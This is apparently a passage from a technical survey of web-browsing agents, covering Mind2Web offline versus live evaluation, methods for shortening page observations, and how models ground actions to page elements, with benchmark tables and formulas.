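Clicking on a text box before typing in it is sensible and would have done no harm on a live site, but Mind2Web marks it wrong because offline evaluation compares the agent's actions with a recording of how one worker did the task. Someone booking a flight can enter either the destination or the date first, but *ScribeAgent* notes that only the recorded order counts. If the agent clicks a link that the worker didn't click, there is usually no saved page to show it next, so the test can't show whether that route would have worked.

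Scoring can also be too strict about which elements count as correct. The rule for acceptable elements should cover the text inside a button, but when the ScribeAgent team followed the procedure in Mind2Web's public code, such inner elements were marked wrong. With more lenient labels, which also accepted some identical elements elsewhere on the page, ScribeAgent's element accuracy and task success rose by an average of 8%. The published rule and the code may not match, or other groups may have run the code differently.

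The best evidence of how much this matters comes from Zheng and colleagues, in the same university group that made Mind2Web. They scored four agents offline and then ran them on the live websites, using 90 tasks. A person watched each live run, stopped harmful actions and judged whether the agent had completed the task. SeeAct, the researchers' own agent, was built on GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images. The figures are task success rates in per cent.

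| Agent | Offline, every step right | Offline, one error allowed | Live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 XL, trained on Mind2Web | 4.4 | 24.4 | 8.9 |
| GPT-4, text only | 1.1 | 12.2 | 13.3 |
| SeeAct | 3.3 | 12.2 | 37.8 |
| SeeAct, with a person finding the element it described | 13.3 | 27.8 | 51.1 |

Flan-T5 XL scored slightly higher than SeeAct offline, and twice as high when one error was allowed. On live sites, Flan-T5 XL completed 8 of the 90 tasks and SeeAct completed 34. The researchers had updated the dates in some tasks and replaced others whose websites had changed, but these changes are unlikely to explain so large a gap. GPT-4 completed only four more live tasks than Flan-T5 XL, so its lead is much less certain. Offline task success underestimated every agent's live performance and ranked the agents in the wrong order.

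Deng and colleagues anticipated part of this problem, acknowledging that an agent fails as soon as it does something the recording doesn't contain, even when that action would have worked. They offered the rule for equivalent elements as a partial remedy and suggested that researchers could replay some of each site from the saved network traffic. The rule helps only with duplicates on one page, and the traffic covers only what the worker's own session loaded, so neither can supply a different route through the site. They also called live testing with human help a promising next step. Zheng and colleagues tested agents this way the following year, and *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025) introduced Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark that runs on live sites.

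There is still a good argument for offline scoring, which Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026) make in *Guides That Cause Actions*. In their early live tests, the same commercial agent's scores differed by up to 20 points between two installations of the same benchmark. With that much noise, a researcher can't tell whether a change in training adds two points. Their offline test, built from successful runs on WebArena, takes less than an hour on one graphics processor and gives a model the same score every time.

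A repeatable score can still be wrong if the recorded labels are wrong. Gan and colleagues had three AI models check 465 test and training steps, most of them flagged as suspicious. The checkers moved the label to a different element in 225 cases and found no suitable element in 128. The researchers also found that a small model with 4 billion parameters, trained on their data, matched the recorded action on about 43% of steps, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, without that training, matched about 26%. They attribute the gap to task-specific training and do not claim that the small model is more capable. Such a score therefore partly measures how well a model has learned the habits of the people who made the recordings.

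### Mind2Web in 2025 and 2026

Much recent work uses Multimodal-Mind2Web, which Zheng and colleagues made for SeeAct. They matched each saved page with its screenshot and had people check that the target was visible and the page had displayed correctly. The training set kept its 1,009 tasks, but the three test sets shrank from 1,341 tasks to 1,013. Flan-T5 XL's step success rates on the new test sets were 53.5%, 41.1% and 38.9%, within about two points of its original results.

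Researchers now use the dataset for both training and testing. *Anticipatory Planning for Multimodal AI Agents* (2026) describes a model trained on Multimodal-Mind2Web and several other collections, and reports its step success averaged over Multimodal-Mind2Web's three test sets. Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026) also train and test on it in *Why Generate a Click?*. Their comparison with earlier systems lists scores of 52.0%, 38.9% and 39.6% for MindAct and 60.4%, 54.6% and 56.6% for Aguvis 7B, a model that works from screenshots. The improvement is much larger on unfamiliar sites than on familiar ones.

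These comparisons are rough, because each group decides which elements its model may choose from. MindAct loses the target on 11 to 15% of steps before its larger model runs. Gan and colleagues show their model a section of the page that always includes the target, with at most 64 candidates. They also report results under the standard protocol, which counts a step as failed if they couldn't show the model its target, and averages scores within each task before averaging across tasks. This lowers their smaller model's Cross-Domain step success from 44.3% to 42.1%.

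The names of the test sets can also mislead. *Beyond Self-Reflection* (2026) tests an agent that stores lessons from past tasks. In its main experiment, the agent builds this memory from the same tasks it is later tested on, so the websites in the "Cross-Website" set are no longer new to it.

Task success has stayed low on the original test sets of 252, 177 and 912 tasks. *SKILL.nb* (2026), which tests reusable workflows on these sets, reports low success for every method it compares and treats its own gains mainly as evidence about single steps. Inspect Evals, a UK government collection of ready-made AI tests, includes a version of the benchmark. Its *Mind2Web* page reports that GPT-4 got 41.7% of steps right on the Cross-Task set and completed 4.5% of the tasks. The developer of this version warned that the unusual multiple-choice format may favour models trained on it and understate what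 general-purpose models can do.

Some groups now report offline and live results together. Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *BrowserForge*, collected 203,238 agent runs, each on a different website, and used some of them to train small models that work from screenshots. The models averaged 43.8% step accuracy on Multimodal-Mind2Web, and training raised task success on Online-Mind2Web from 25.7% to 33.3%. A model with 43.8% step accuracy would complete well under 1% of seven-step tasks if every step had to match a recording, so most of its successes on live sites probably include steps that an offline test would mark wrong.

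## How can a long page be shortened without losing the element that matters?

Most of the text a model reads about a page is irrelevant to its task. In the Mind2Web recordings, Kwon and Lee found that people typically took six actions on a page during a task, while the page held thousands of DOM nodes. Observation reduction means removing some of the page's text before the model reads it. Shorter input costs less, gets a faster reply, and may make it easier for a weaker model to find the right element. But the harness may delete the element that the next action needs, and then even a perfect model can't select it.

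### Fixed rules

The simplest method is to cut off the text at a set length. *FocusAgent* (Kerboua, Omidi Shayegan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with GPT-4.1 on WorkArena L1, the benchmark's basic level, which has 33 kinds of task in ten versions each. The agent completed 53.6% of the tasks with up to 40,000 tokens of input and 44.5% with up to 5,000. On 381 WebArena tasks, the same reduction in the limit lowered success from 36.5% to 29.1%.

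Other rules depend on the kind of element. A harness can delete every HTML element that the accessibility tree leaves out. *Revisiting Observation Reduction for Web Agents* (Enomoto, Obara and colleagues, 2026) found that this removed about half of a WorkArena page's HTML in 0.27 seconds. *WebChallenger* (2026) instead describes rules that divide the DOM into sections. The program keeps splitting the tree until each part is small enough or has a tag that marks a group, such as `form` or `table`, and it treats neighbouring elements with the same tag and class as one list. On the hotel site, the search form would become one section and the row of result cards another.

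Fixed rules are fast and predictable. But they shorten a page the same way for every task, so they can't drop the result cards when the user only wants to change the number of guests.

### Ranking by similarity to the task

A harness can also split the page into chunks, score each chunk against the task, and keep the best ones. BM25, a formula long used in search engines, does this by counting shared words. For a query $q$ (the task and the earlier actions) and a chunk $d$,

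$$\text{score}(d,q)=\sum_{t\in q}\text{IDF}(t)\,\frac{f(t,d)\,(k_1+1)}{f(t,d)+k_1\left(1-b+b\,|d|/\bar{L}\right)}$$

Here $f(t,d)$ is the number of times the word $t$ occurs in the chunk, and $\text{IDF}(t)$ is larger for words that occur in few chunks. The rest of the formula, including the constants $k_1$ and $b$, keeps chunks longer than the average length $\bar{L}$ from scoring higher just because they contain more words.

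A word in the request adds nothing to a chunk's score if the chunk doesn't contain it. If the request is "find a hotel in Paris for three people", the guests dropdown scores zero because it contains "guests" and "3" but not "people" or "three". A link to "Hotel gift cards" scores higher because it contains "hotel".

Embeddings are meant to match texts by meaning even when their words differ. A neural network turns each text into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The harness ranks the chunks by the cosine of the angle between their vectors and the query's. "People" and "guests" should have fairly similar vectors. MindAct's small ranking model also scores elements by meaning, although it reads the task and the element together.

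### A language model that picks lines

Kerboua and colleagues' agent, FocusAgent, uses a small language model to filter the page. The harness numbers the lines of the accessibility tree and gives them to the small model with the task. The small model reasons briefly and replies with the ranges of line numbers to keep. The harness deletes the other lines, leaves a note of how many it removed, and passes the result to the main model.

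This table shows their results on WorkArena L1, with GPT-4.1 as the main model. The cost covers all 330 tasks. The standard error of each success rate is just under three percentage points.

| Filter | Share of tree removed | Success | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 53.6% | $55.6 |
| BM25, 200-token chunks | 56% | 45.8% | $23.3 |
| BM25, 400-token chunks | 32% | 53.3% | $34.3 |
| Qwen3 embeddings, 200-token chunks | 54% | 44.8% | $24.1 |
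| Qwen3 embeddings, 400-token chunks | 30% | 53.0% | $32.0 |
| FocusAgent with GPT-4.1-mini | 56% | 51.5% | $45.1 |
| FocusAgent with GPT-5-mini | 61% | 53.2% | $38.1 |

The two ranking methods lost eight or nine points when they removed more than half of the tree. Kerboua and colleagues suggest this is because the methods drop parts of the page that the task never mentions but that the agent needs to understand where it is. FocusAgent removed as much with almost no loss, but BM25 with larger chunks did just as well for less money, because FocusAgent's small model has to read the whole tree.

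That reading sets a minimum for how much the filter must remove. Suppose the page has $N$ tokens, the main model costs $p$ per token, the small model costs $r$, and the filter removes a share $x$. Filtering saves money only if

$$rN + p(1-x)N < pN, \quad\text{that is,}\quad x > r/p$$

In these tests, the agent's model cost $2 per million tokens and the filter cost $0.40, so filtering saved money only when it removed more than 20% of the page.

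The wording of the small model's instructions also mattered. On 114 WebArena tasks from its Reddit-like forum, the agent completed 52.6% with instructions to keep a line if in doubt, 47.8% with instructions to discard anything that seemed irrelevant, and 39.5% with instructions that didn't mention doubtful lines. With standard errors near five points, only the gap between the highest and lowest rates is likely to be real.

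The effect also depends on the main model. With Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, FocusAgent raised success on WorkArena L1 from 27.0% with the full tree to 38.2%. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it lowered success from 56.7% to 52.7% on WorkArena and from 44.6% to 39.9% on WebArena. Most of Claude's failures occurred because the filter returned too little of the page.

### Keywords from a model, scores from a program

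The system in *Prune4Web* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses an ordinary program to shorten the page, so no language model is ever given all of it. A planning model first uses a screenshot to write the next small step, such as "type Paris in the City box". A model then turns that step into a few weighted keywords. The program uses these to score the page's elements and passes the 20 highest-scoring ones to the model that picks the target.

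The score of an element $e$ is

$$\text{Score}(e)=\sum_{a}\sum_{k} w_k\,\alpha(k,a)\,\beta_a$$

where $a$ runs over the element's pieces of text and $k$ over the keywords. The weight of the keyword is $w_k$, $\alpha$ measures how well the keyword matches, and $\beta_a$ depends on where the text comes from. When Enomoto and colleagues rebuilt the method, they set $\alpha$ to 1 for an exact match and 0.6 for one matching word in a longer text. They set $\beta_a$ to 1 for visible text and 0.5 for a class name or `id`.

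Suppose the only keyword is "city", with a weight of 40. The text box, with the caption "City" and `id="city"`, scores $40 \times 1 \times 1 + 40 \times 1 \times 0.5 = 60$. A link called "City guides" scores $40 \times 0.6 \times 1 = 24$.

Before scoring, Prune4Web keeps only elements whose tag or role marks them as interactive, and attaches any other text to the nearest one. On the hotel form, this step would remove the `div` that works as the Search button. The word "Search" might then be attached to the crosshair button beside it, which does something else.

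Zhang and colleagues tested the filter on 1,101 examples from Multimodal-Mind2Web, giving it the correct small step each time. With the filter, a trained model with 3 billion parameters picked the right element in 88.3% of examples, compared with 46.8% for the same model trained on unfiltered HTML. GPT-4o wrote the steps from recordings that include the answer, so they may well describe the target more clearly than a planner would on a live site.

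Their live test is much weaker evidence. On 30 online tasks, GPT-4o completed 42.1% whether it used the keyword program or chose the top elements itself. GPT-4o-mini completed 31.6% with the program and 26.3% without it. These percentages fit 19 scored tasks rather than 30, which would mean GPT-4o-mini completed one more task with the program.

### Merging and grouping

The methods so far delete lines or elements. D2Snap, the algorithm behind the compressed HTML that Schiepanski and Piël tested on 52 page states, mostly merges them. They first asked GPT-4o to rate every HTML tag and attribute from 0 to 1 for how much it helps a user understand a page. A `section` got 0.90 and a `div` got 0.30. D2Snap then works through the DOM with three adjustable settings:

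- Nested containers merge, and the higher-rated tag survives. A `div` inside a `section` becomes part of the `section`.
- Within each block of text, an algorithm called TextRank ranks the sentences, and D2Snap drops the lowest.
- Attributes rated below a threshold disappear. At a threshold of 0.6, a link's address (0.9) stays and an input's `type` (0.3) goes.

D2Snap converts headings, tables and other formatted text to Markdown, a lighter notation. It keeps real controls unchanged, but it treats the hotel's Search `div` as a container and can merge it into the wrapper around the form. The word "Search" would then remain in the text but no longer have its own element.

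Kwon and Lee's method, Region4Web, divides the accessibility tree into regions by purpose. They argue that fixed rules can't do this, because a grid of identical cards may be a list of separate products on one page and a single display of reviews on another. A small neural network works up from the bottom of the tree and decides whether to merge each child node with its parent or make it a separate region. A small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, then labels each region with its purpose, such as "search form", and summarizes its current state. To train both models, Kwon and Lee had GPT-5-mini divide 21,974 pages into regions and check the results, then kept only the 2,052 pages on which it found no mistakes.

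When the agent opens a page, the main model reads each region's purpose and summary and chooses the regions it needs. The harness shows those in full and lists the others by purpose only. In the Mind2Web recordings, 52.9% of steps within a page changed nothing in the DOM, so while the agent stays on the page, the harness updates this text with what has changed instead of rebuilding it. If the agent chose badly, it can use the `view_all` action to see the whole page.

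Using region summaries written by Qwen3-0.6B cut the page text per step by 43% on average, to 3,671 tokens, across four main models on WebArena. Success rose by 1.7 to 3.0 percentage points for each model. A gain that small could be chance for any one model, but all four improved. With GPT-5.1, the median total text per task fell by only 25%, because the main model also has to read the summaries and sometimes the full page. That total excludes the text Qwen3-0.6B reads to write the summaries.

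In *Signal-Driven Observation for Long-Horizon Web Agents*, Gaur and Lane (2026) propose separating reading from acting. A separate model call would read the full DOM and return only the relevant elements. It would run again only after a signal such as a new address, a newly visible control or a failed action. They present this as a design with open problems.

### Minimal failure sets

Comparing these methods by running agents is slow. Enomoto and colleagues needed 232 hours of computing to test 11 methods, in 32 configurations, on just 33 WorkArena tasks. They therefore looked for a way to identify in advance which parts of each page the agent needs.

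They treat the HTML at step $s$, written $H_s$, as a set of small entries. Each entry pairs an element's identifier with one piece of information about it: its tag, its text or one attribute. The hotel's last dropdown option, for example, has the entry (19, text), which holds "3 guests". They take a run in which the agent succeeded, delete a set of entries $X$ from the page at step $s$, and let the agent continue. If the task now fails, $f(X)=1$, and otherwise $f(X)=0$. The minimal failure set is the smallest set whose removal makes the task fail:

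$$X^* = \arg\min_{X\subseteq H_s,\; f(X)=1} |X|$$

A reduction method $\mathcal{R}$ turns $H_s$ into a shorter page $\mathcal{R}(H_s)$. Its coverage is the share of recorded pages on which it keeps the whole failure set. Writing $\hat{X}$ for the approximate set found for each page and $\mathcal{D}$ for the collection of pages,

$$\text{Coverage}(\mathcal{R})=\frac{|\{(H_s,\hat{X})\in\mathcal{D} : \hat{X}\subseteq\mathcal{R}(H_s)\}|}{|\mathcal{D}|}$$

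The reduction ratio is the average share of the page's characters that remains:

$$\text{RR}(\mathcal{R})=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{\mathcal{D}}\frac{|\mathcal{R}(H_s)|}{|H_s|}$$

A good method has high coverage and a low ratio. Keeping the full page gives perfect coverage, with a ratio of 1.

Testing every possible set of deletions would take far too long, so Enomoto and colleagues let the agents choose where to start. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.1 attempted the 33 WorkArena tasks and listed the entries relevant to their action at each step. The researchers deleted all the listed entries and ran the agent to the end of the task twice. If it failed both times, they restored some of the entries to narrow down the cause. If the agent still failed, they ruled out the restored entries and searched the rest, until restoring any one of the entries still deleted fixed the problem.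 To save time during this search, they checked only whether the agent repeated the same wrong action.

The researchers sampled 321 steps from 63 successful WorkArena runs. Deleting the listed entries caused repeated failure at only 81 of these steps, which yielded 59 usable sets. At the other steps, the agent could presumably recover or find another route. In 80% of the sets, deleting a single entry was enough to make the task fail. The researchers also built 42 sets from WebLinx, a collection of recorded browsing sessions used to test agents one step at a time.

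Coverage predicted the agent's success rate well across the 32 configurations, with a rank correlation of 0.89 on WorkArena and 0.71 on WebLinx (1 would mean identical rankings). Longer pages have both higher coverage and higher success, but the correlations were still 0.88 and 0.79 after controlling for length. When the researchers measured coverage on some kinds of WorkArena task and success on others, the average correlation was 0.84. Measuring coverage took 48 minutes of computing instead of 232 hours.

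Coverage can misjudge whether a method kept what the agent needs. If either of two buttons would do the job, the failure set contains both, and a method that keeps only one counts as a miss. If the agent needs two separate fields, the search may find only one, and a method that deletes the other still counts as a hit. Coverage also can't score Region4Web's summaries, because it applies only to methods that select parts of the HTML.

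### Time and success on the same tasks

Enomoto and colleagues also ran the agents with the open-weight model Qwen3.5-122B. The table gives the WorkArena results. The last column shows the number of successes in 66 runs (33 tasks, twice each), with each method at the setting that came closest to keeping a fifth of the HTML.

| Method | Time to shorten one page | Total time per step | HTML kept | Successes |
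|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full HTML | 0.01 s | 65.7 s | 100% | 32 |
| Accessibility-tree pruning | 0.27 s | 34.8 s | 50% | 24 |
| BM25 | 0.12 s | 30.6 s | 24% | 8 |
| Embeddings | 2.95 s | 34.2 s | 26% | 19 |
| Prune4Web | 28.3 s | 79.7 s | 10% | 16 |
| FocusAgent | 105.7 s | 210.5 s | 22% | 21 |
| Optimised program | 0.10 s | 30.2 s | 18% | 27 |

The first column comes from the coverage tests. Shortening took longer during the live runs, at 54 seconds per step for Prune4Web and 186 for FocusAgent. Both figures are probably much higher than in the original designs, because Enomoto and colleagues ran both filters on a model with 397 billion parameters and had FocusAgent read full HTML. For the original Prune4Web, Zhang and colleagues trained a keyword model with half a billion parameters. For the original FocusAgent, Kerboua and colleagues used small models on the much shorter accessibility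 tree.

BM25 had only 8 successes here, though it did well in Kerboua and colleagues' tests. In those tests it kept about two-thirds of an accessibility tree in large chunks, while here it ranked single HTML elements and kept a quarter of the page. It failed on a task that involved creating a user account, where the agent had to choose the date format `dd/MM/yyyy` from a dropdown. That text shares no word with the task, so BM25 missed it even when it could keep 500 elements.

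The optimised program came from GEPA, a tool in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and builds on the versions that score best. A version earned a point for a page only if it kept the whole failure set and cut the HTML to a fifth or less. Training used the same 33 kinds of task with different details and took 70 calls to Gemini 2.5 Flash and a little over an hour. The winning program keeps every form control and link, anything that shares a word with the task or the earlier actions, and a fixed list of attributes.

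Shortening the page made each step 2.2 times faster than using the full HTML and kept 84% of the original success rate. The loss of 5 successes across only 66 tasks could be chance. On WebLinx, a program trained for that dataset was 3.1 times faster and kept 89% of the success rate, but the small loss was statistically significant.

A program tuned on one site may fail on another. On WorkArena, deleting every `class` attribute lowered coverage by about 10 percentage points. The optimised program also deletes `class`, which made the agent click the wrong control in one task. On the hotel form, the WorkArena program would delete the Search button, because its list of controls doesn't include `div` and the request doesn't contain the word "search".

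### Stronger models and full HTML

In the live runs, full HTML produced the most successes. Earlier in the year, *Read More, Think More* (Enomoto, Obara and colleagues, 2026) compared full HTML with the accessibility tree on all 330 tasks of WorkArena L1, using a range of models. The HTML included layout information from the stylesheets. For GPT-5.1, it averaged 56,653 tokens per step, and the tree averaged 6,720. The table shows success rates.

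| Model | Accessibility tree | Full HTML | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, high reasoning effort | 55.8% | 73.3% | +17.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.4% | 67.0% | +14.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, large thinking budget | 45.5% | 56.7% | +11.2 |
| GPT-5.1, low reasoning effort | 49.1% | 57.9% | +8.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, small thinking budget | 28.5% | 34.5% | +6.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 45.0% | 39.8% | −5.2 |
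| o3-mini | 39.7% | 32.1% | −7.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b, high reasoning effort | 46.7% | 38.8% | −7.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 18.2% | 3.6% | −14.6 |
| gpt-oss-20b, high reasoning effort | 46.4% | 27.6% | −18.8 |

The researchers describe this as a split between stronger and weaker models, using proprietary models as a proxy for the stronger ones. But gpt-oss-20b and Gemini 2.5 Flash did equally well with the tree, and with HTML one improved while the other got worse. The ability to handle long input probably matters more than general skill. In the two pairs of GPT-5.1 and Gemini results, extra reasoning also helped models use the longer input.

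To see why, Enomoto and colleagues counted the actions that the browser couldn't carry out. With HTML, gpt-oss-20b much more often named an element identifier that didn't exist on the page. Gemini did the same with a small thinking budget but not with a large one, and GPT-5.1 hardly changed. Every model less often clicked an element that was covering the target, especially the stronger models. The researchers suspect that the stronger models used the `z-index` values in the HTML, which determine which element lies on top, but they did not test this by removing the values.

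The gains came mostly from a few kinds of task. For Claude, 11.8 of the 14.6 points came from filtering lists, and GPT-5.1 gained mainly on filtering, sorting and reading charts. Nearly all the models did slightly worse at filling in forms with HTML than with the tree. Every task ran on ServiceNow software, so the size of the advantage on other sites is uncertain.

In the same paper, giving GPT-5.1 the accessibility trees from the previous nine steps as well as the current one raised its success rate from 55.8% to 58.8%, but used 39,011 tokens per step. Sending only the differences between steps gave the same success rate with 13,670 tokens. Most of the other models also improved with the history, and they tended to repeat the same action less often.

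### When shortening pays

Shortening a page cuts the cost and raises the success rate for a model that copes badly with long input. For a strong model, it cuts the cost but lowers the success rate. If GPT-5.1 takes about as many steps with either format, full HTML uses roughly six times as many input tokens per completed task as the accessibility tree. The extra cost may be worth paying for a booking that must be right, but much less so for collecting prices from a thousand pages.

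Shortening a page makes the agent faster only if it takes less time than it saves. In Enomoto and colleagues' live runs, the optimised program cut the main model's reading and answering time from 47 seconds per step to 12. A filter that takes more than about 35 seconds per step would therefore make the agent slower, and with a faster main model the limit would be lower still. Using fewer tokens doesn't always make an agent faster. Satish, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Savings*, compressed the growing histories of coding agents across nearly 35,000 runs. In some of their tests on command-line tasks, agents that used about a third of the tokens took 20% to 80% longer to finish.

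The longer the task, the more likely a filter is to delete the target at some step, as with MindAct's ranker. In the Multimodal-Mind2Web test, the trained Prune4Web filter kept the right element among its 20 candidates about 97.5% of the time. If steps are independent, the chance of keeping it at all ten steps of a task is about 78%. Letting the agent restore the full page limits the damage, and Region4Web's agent used `view_all` to do this in 38% of tasks. Removing exact duplicates and sending only what has changed save tokens with little risk of losing the target, so they make sense for almost any agent. A filter that predicts which elements matter is easier to justify when the model struggles with long pages or when the site is familiar enough to tune the filter on.

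## How does the model say which element it means?

Once the model has read the page, it replies with an action, and most actions need a target. A model can correctly decide to press Search and still fail if the harness can't identify the intended element. Researchers use the term grounding for turning an intention into a reference to the right element or position. The model can target an element (an element-level action) or a point on the screenshot (a coordinate action).

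### Six ways to point at Search

The table shows what a model might write to press the Search button on the hotel form. The numbers are invented.

| Way of pointing | The model's reply |
|---|---|
| Description in words | text "Search", type BUTTON |
| Multiple choice | C |
| Element identifier | `click [3]` |
| Numbered label on the screenshot | `click [3]` |
| Selector or code | `page.locator("#go").click()` |
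| Coordinates | `mouse_click(x=1120, y=300)` |

A description in words needs little preparation, because the harness only has to search the DOM for an element with that text and type. This search fails on the hotel form, where the blue rectangle looks like a button but is a `div`. If the harness ignores the type and matches only the text, it may find another "Search" in the site's menu. The crosshair button has no text to match.

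In MindAct, the model answers a multiple-choice question in which each letter stands for a particular element, so its answer identifies the element unambiguously. This only works if the right element is among the options.

Element identifiers extend the same idea to the whole page. In an example from *WebArena*, the observation contains `[1582] Add to Cart`, and the model outputs `click [1582]`. The model can still write a number that isn't on the page, as gpt-oss-20b often did when it was given full HTML. The harness can catch that mistake, as in *LoWAgent* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for web agents, where clicking a nonexistent element produces an error message in the next observation. A wrong number that matches another element is worse, because the harness clicks that element and reports no error.

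Identifiers also go out of date. The prompt often includes earlier steps, so a model may copy a number from an old version of the page. *WEBSERV* (2025), an environment for training web agents, uses identifiers that stay the same after small changes to the DOM.

The model can't act directly on an element that has no identifier, such as the Search button in BrowserGym's text. It could try pressing Enter in the city box instead, but that works only if the site's script responds to that key.

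Code is a more flexible way to specify an element. Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues show that an agent can press an "Upvote" button on a forum by its identifier, by its coordinates, or with Playwright code that finds the post containing "17705" and takes its first button. Similar code could find the Book button on a particular hotel's card. But to write such code, the model needs information about how the page is built. On the hotel form, the selector `#go` works, but the accessibility tree doesn't show that `id`. `page.get_by_role("button", name="Search")` finds nothing because the search button is a `div` with no role. Searching for the text "Search" works unless the page also has a heading such as "Search hotels", because Playwright then finds two matches and raises an error.

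*WEBSERV* criticises free-form code as unstable and dependent on knowledge of a particular library. In preliminary runs for *WebChoreArena* (2025), a benchmark of tedious web tasks, GPT-5 completed 50.0% of 102 tasks with BrowserGym's ordinary actions and 19.6% with BrowserGym Code, a variant that presumably has the model write Python. The two agents may also differ in other ways.

Coordinates avoid the problem of names and roles. A click at the right point presses the Search `div` or the crosshair as easily as a real button. But the model has to locate the target accurately and use the same scale as the harness. *HyMobileAgent* (2026), which describes an agent for phones, uses a scale from 0 to 1000 in each direction so that the same model works on screens of different sizes. In a browser window of 1280 by 720 pixels, the point (1120, 300) becomes (875, 417) on that scale. If the harness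 treats those numbers as pixels, it clicks 245 pixels too far left and 117 too low.

### Labels drawn on the screenshot

Early image-reading models were poor at giving coordinates. In *Set-of-Mark Prompting Unleashes Extraordinary Visual Grounding in GPT-4V*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) had the model answer with a label instead. They used a separate program to divide the picture into regions, such as a laptop or a lamp, and drew a label on each. In a small test on photographs, GPT-4V with these labels was better than a model trained for the task at finding the object that matched a description.

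A label at the centre of a large region may land on a smaller object, so the method labels the smallest regions first. For each larger region, it ignores any part that smaller ones cover and puts the label at the point farthest from the edges of what remains. If a region is so small that the label would hide it, the label goes slightly to one side.

On a web page, the harness can skip the first step because the browser already has each element's position. BrowserGym gives rectangles in the screenshot's pixel coordinates and marks which elements should get a box. *LoWAgent* gives a link the same number in the screenshot as in the text, so the model can use the same actions with either. The harness still has to choose which elements to label, and could easily leave out the Search `div`.

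Web pages are also crowded and full of numbers, as in a calendar for choosing check-in dates. Yang, Zhang and colleagues advise against numeric labels on such pictures.

### SeeAct's comparison in 2024

Zheng and colleagues compared three of these methods in SeeAct. GPT-4V first looked at the screenshot and described the next action in words, such as clicking the "Find Your Truck" button on a rental site. SeeAct then had to find the element, in one of three ways:

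- Attributes: GPT-4V gave the element's text and type, and a program searched the DOM for a match. If it found several, GPT-4V chose between them.
- Textual choices: MindAct's ranking model picked 50 candidates, and GPT-4V chose from their HTML in groups of 17.
- Image annotation: SeeAct drew a box around each candidate, with a label at the bottom left, and GPT-4V replied with a label. This is close to Set-of-Mark.

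For comparison, people also read GPT-4V's descriptions and picked the elements described. The table shows the step success rate, in per cent, on 30 tasks from each test set of Multimodal-Mind2Web.

| Grounding method | Cross-Task | Cross-Website | Cross-Domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes | 16.1 | 12.1 | 19.0 |
| Image annotation | 20.3 | 13.9 | 23.7 |
| Textual choices | 39.1 | 32.7 | 42.0 |
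| A person | 61.9 | 65.0 | 62.1 |

Textual choices did about twice as well as the other two automatic methods, but a person scored 20 to 32 percentage points higher. Grounding errors therefore account for between a third and a half of the failures with textual choices. In the rest, GPT-4V planned either the wrong action or one that differed from the recording.

Zheng and colleagues also examined 100 cases in which GPT-4V described the right action but image annotation led to the wrong element. In 54, the target had no label, and GPT-4V invented one instead of answering "NA" as instructed. In the other 46, it found the right box but gave the wrong label. Labels that worked on photographs of a few objects were much less useful on a dense web page.

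CogAgent, an early model trained to give coordinates directly, got only 13% to 18% of steps right in the same study, though that score also depends on how well it planned the actions.

### Clicking accuracy since then

Models have become much better at clicking the right point. The usual tests give a model a screenshot and an instruction and ask for the target's position. The answer counts as correct if the point lies inside the target's rectangle (*DRS-GUI*, 2026). ScreenSpot covers phone, desktop and web interfaces. ScreenSpot-v2 corrected 11.3% of its examples, which had wrong rectangles or ambiguous instructions. *ScreenSpot-Pro* (2025) is harder, with high-resolution screenshots of professional software, including engineering and programming tools.

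According to *GUI-Spotlight* (2025), the open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B hit 26.8% of the targets on ScreenSpot-Pro without further training. GUI-Spotlight, a model of similar size that narrows its focus over several passes, hit 52.8%. *GroundAnything* (September 2026) reported 75.96% for its own model and 93.17% for GPT-6 Astra.

Ordinary web pages are closer to the ScreenSpot-v2 benchmark, where even small models now do well. *GUI-C²* (2026) reports 87.8% for a model with 3 billion parameters, *Seg2Click* (2026) reports 94.10% for one with 9 billion, and GroundAnything's model reached 95.60%. Seg2Click's model marks the click area on the image instead of writing out coordinates.

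Claims about which small model is best need care because a comparison can leave out higher scores. Seg2Click scored 55.22% on ScreenSpot-Pro, 7.52 points ahead of the strongest published system in its comparison. That system's 47.7% is lower than the score GUI-Spotlight had reported a year earlier. The comparison may omit GUI-Spotlight's score because Seg2Click was tested without a zoom-in pass, while GUI-Spotlight narrows its focus in stages.

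The rectangle test can also mark a useful click as wrong. On the hotel form, clicking the caption "City" puts the cursor in the text box because the HTML links the two, but the caption lies outside the box's rectangle. *Right Click, Wrong Box* (2026) proposes grading a click by its effect instead. This may change scores only slightly, since another recent study, ConClick, used a model as a judge and estimated that at most 6% of clicks on the wrong element were valid alternatives.

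These tests also require little planning from the model, since each instruction already identifies the target. In Yin and colleagues' tests on altered websites, agents that worked only from screenshots often got stuck repeating the same action. Such failures to act made up 57% of the failed runs the researchers classified for these agents, compared with 7% for agents that read the page as text. The screenshot agents used Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, all older than GPT-6 Astra.

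### What the model is allowed to do

Action spaces differ between harnesses. *WebArena* offers twelve actions. Five act on the page: clicking, hovering, typing, pressing a key combination and scrolling. Three open, close or switch tabs, three go back, forward or to a given address, and one does nothing.

BrowserGym's list for the same tasks has fifteen actions (*SkillAny*, 2026). The additions let the agent choose from a dropdown, send the user a message, and report that a task can't be done. The harness translates each action into Playwright code and sends the model an error message if it can't parse the reply. Researchers can change the list for each benchmark. For example, the agent doesn't need tab actions for MiniWoB's single-page tasks.

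Many harnesses ask for a structured reply with a fixed set of fields, each with its own type. In *WebFactory* (2026), these are an action, a point and a text, written in JSON, a standard format for structured data. A reply in this style for the hotel form might be:

```
{"action": "click", "point": [1120, 300], "text": ""}
```

A harness can reject a malformed reply before acting on the page. The Prune4Web harness of Zhang and colleagues, for example, rejects anything outside its list of actions. But checking the format doesn't catch a wrong target, because the wrong button also has a valid number.

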